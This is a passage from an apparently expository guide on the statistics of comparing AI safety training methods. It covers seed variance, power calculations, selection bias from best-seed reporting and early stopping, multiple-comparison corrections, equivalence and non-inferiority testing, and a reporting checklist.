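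A pilot can use more model calls than the evaluation it plans. Qiu's pilot used 2,560 calls and one evaluation used 1,600, so a pilot of that size is worthwhile only if a team will run many evaluations. Published results can replace a pilot. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks, results from three earlier systems were enough to predict a typical new system's variation to within about 13%. These predictions are for single scores, not for differences between two methods.

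Seed variance is harder to estimate from a pilot because each observation is a training run. The team in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and changed only the training seed. Three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The team calculated how many seeds per method it would need for 90% power:

$$n_s = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28) \times 4.4}{\delta}\right)^2$$

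This gives about 11 seeds for its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. For 80% power, the numbers would be 8 and 30. The team didn't have the resources to run enough seeds for either effect, and concluded that differences between single runs at this scale are noise. The scores measured the accuracy of Greek reasoning, and safety scores may vary more or less across seeds.

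The seed counts are also very uncertain. With three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Putting those limits into the formula gives anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds for the 6.3-point effect.

Adding runs improves an estimate only slowly. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) gives a table of required seeds for speech models, based on six runs, and warns that the entries are accurate only to an order of magnitude. One entry is 94 seeds, which the paper describes as "more than anyone will train". The requirement also fell from five seeds with 460 hours of speech to one seed with 960 hours, so a number taken from a different set-up may be badly wrong.

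A laboratory can allow for this by planning for a larger standard deviation than the pilot's, such as one and a half times as large, which multiplies the required seeds by 2.25. It should be wary of *bootstrap power analysis*, which Ulmer and colleagues include in their package. This method raises every pilot score by a fixed proportion to make an artificial second sample, then repeatedly resamples both and counts how often a test finds the difference. With few seeds, resampling understates the variance between runs, so the method tends to overstate the power.

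### When only one run is affordable

A laboratory with one checkpoint per method can still compare those two checkpoints, but to make a claim about the methods it has to use a seed variance estimated in a similar experiment. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* uses the rule that two single runs must differ by more than 2.77 standard deviations, which is $1.96\sqrt{2}$, before the gap exceeds what seeds alone would produce. In the example, the standard deviation between training runs is 3 points, so the threshold is 8.3 points. Including the variation from templates and responses raises it to 9.4 points, so the observed gap of 6 points would not be enough.

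The report should state the borrowed value and the threshold for a value twice as large. A gap of a few points is below the thresholds for both values, so the report can conclude only that one checkpoint of method B was safer than one checkpoint of method A.

If there is money for a little more training, it is worth repeating the cheapest stage, because this gives a lower limit on the variation between full runs. The team fine-tuning in Greek ran this check after several weeks of building new datasets to fix differences that turned out to be smaller than the effect of the seed.

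### Decisions made after seeing the scores

A well-planned experiment can still mislead if the researchers choose which results to report, or when to stop, after seeing the scores.

*Choosing the best seed.* If training runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the safest of five runs is on average 3.5 points below the method's mean. Comparing the best of five runs of a new method with one run of an old one therefore favors the new method by an average of 3.5 points, even if the methods are identical. Comparing the best of five runs of each method is still biased if their standard deviations differ. If one method's standard deviation is 6 points and the other's is 3, the first method's best run will look 3.5 points safer on average, even if the means are equal.

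The same kind of luck affects the choice of prompts, so Chang and colleagues used half of each model's responses to find the most effective jailbreaks and the other half to measure their effectiveness.

Dropping bad runs has the same effect as choosing good ones. If the Greek fine-tuning team had excluded the run that scored 68.7%, calling it a training failure, the standard deviation would have fallen from 4.4 points to 0.1. Researchers should decide beforehand what counts as a failed run, using criteria other than the safety score. Reveron-Fonseca fixed his rule for generating seeds before the first run, and his software stopped after any failure until he repeated the run with the same seed.

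Adding seeds until the result is significant raises the false-positive rate, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. If researchers test normally distributed data at five equally spaced points and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, the false-positive rate is 14%. With ten tests it is 19%, and it keeps rising with more tests.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of seeds in advance. Researchers who want to be able to stop early can plan a few tests and use a stricter significance threshold for each, such as 0.01 for five tests. They can also add runs after looking at the results without having planned to, provided they label the result exploratory. Reveron-Fonseca used that label for a comparison he added after seeing 46 of 80 runs.

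*Testing many benchmarks.* If two methods are equally safe and researchers compare them on ten independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 0.05 threshold is 40%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten needs a p-value below 0.005. The *Holm correction* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. It protects against false positives as well as the Bonferroni correction does and never finds fewer differences.

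Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power. With ten benchmarks and the Bonferroni threshold, the laboratory's minimum detectable difference would rise from 7.4 to 9.7 points. Its actual p-value of about 0.03 would no longer be significant after correction for even two benchmarks.

Naming one main benchmark in advance avoids most of this problem. Results on the other benchmarks can then be treated as exploratory, as *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a comparison of refusals in English and Somali, does with its results for individual risk categories. Other analysis choices are also best made in advance. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) lists 29 analysis decisions that could have affected his results, and finds that replacing his language-model judge with a keyword search would have changed four of five exploratory findings.

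### Showing that two methods are about equally safe

Summaries often report "not significant" as "equally safe." Suppose the laboratory tests a cheaper method C with the same design and finds an unsafe-response rate half a percentage point higher than method A's. The p-value is about 0.85, but the 95% interval runs from C being 5 points safer than A to 6 points less safe. The experiment hasn't found a difference, but it doesn't provide good evidence that the methods are equally safe either.

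Researchers use an *equivalence test* to check whether the difference is small enough to ignore. They first set a margin $m$. They test two hypotheses, that the true difference is $m$ or more and that it is $-m$ or less, each at the 5% level. If they reject both, they conclude that the difference lies within the margin. The *two one-sided tests* procedure gives the same result as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$.

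For method C the 90% interval is −4.0 to 5.0 points, so the laboratory can't claim equivalence within 2 points. It could claim equivalence within 6 points, but few people would call a rise from 30% to 36% negligible.

A *non-inferiority test* uses only one of the two hypotheses. It suits a laboratory that would adopt method C for its cost and needs to rule out only an increase in unsafe responses, not a decrease. Method C passes if the upper end of the 90% interval for the increase is below the margin.

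A difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Gringras tested six finished models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of *scaffold*, software that calls a model repeatedly to complete a task. Before collecting more than 60,000 scored responses, he chose to treat differences within 2 points as negligible. Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which was significantly different from zero but within that margin. The third lowered it by 7.3 points. The effects on individual models differed widely from these averages. On one benchmark, the third scaffold lowered one model's score by 16.8 points and raised another's by 18.8.

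The equivalence margin has to be chosen first because it can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ways of routing text through a language model's subnetworks. Five of the ten pairs of methods were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the model's prediction error, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. The interval also has to include seed variance, because in the same paper two seeds of one design differed significantly when the test data were resampled without retraining the models.

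Some researchers report the smallest equivalence margin that their data would satisfy, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For method C, that margin would be 5.0 points. Readers can compare it with their own margin, but reporting it does not count as passing an equivalence test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds, meaning that they rule out larger effects but do not establish that smaller ones are unimportant.

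A sensible margin depends on the failure rate and how harmful the failures are. A margin of two percentage points may be strict for a model that fails 30% of the time, but it would allow a 1% failure rate to triple. For rare failures, a margin on the ratio of the two rates is easier to defend.

Showing that two methods are equivalent takes far more data than most researchers expect. If the true difference is zero, 80% power requires a standard error no larger than the margin divided by 2.93. For a margin of 2 points, that is 0.68 points, about a quarter of the laboratory's standard error. Reaching it would take roughly 80 seeds per method and more than 1,000 templates. If the true difference isn't zero, even more data is needed, and *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that the amount grows without limit as the difference approaches the margin. With a few training runs per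 method, a laboratory can usually rule out only large losses of safety.

### What to report

Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses below each score, with the numbers of questions and clusters alongside. For a comparison, he adds the difference, its confidence interval and the correlation between the two models' scores, which helps others plan their own experiments. A comparison of safety methods also needs details of the training runs. The report should state:

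- **The claim:** whether it covers only the tested checkpoints and prompts, or also new training runs and new prompts.
- **The training runs:** how many each method had, what differed between them, which ones shared a base model, and which ones the researchers discarded and why.
- **The hyperparameter search:** how much tuning each method received.
- **The prompts:** the numbers of templates, requests and prompts, and where they came from.
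- **The responses:** the number per prompt and the temperature.
- **The judge:** its name, its instructions, and its error rates on human-labelled responses from each method.
- **The scores:** every checkpoint's unsafe-response rate, as well as the averages.
- **The difference:** its size in percentage points, its confidence interval, the method used to calculate the interval, and the sources of variation included.
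- **The plan:** the minimum detectable difference, the variances behind it, the stopping rule, and any changes made after seeing results.
- **The other comparisons:** how many benchmarks, metrics and methods the researchers tested, how they corrected for this, and which results are exploratory.
- **The margin, for any claim of equal safety:** its size, the reason for it, and when the researchers set it.
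- **The data:** each label with its checkpoint, template, request, prompt and response number, so that others can recalculate the standard error for a different claim.
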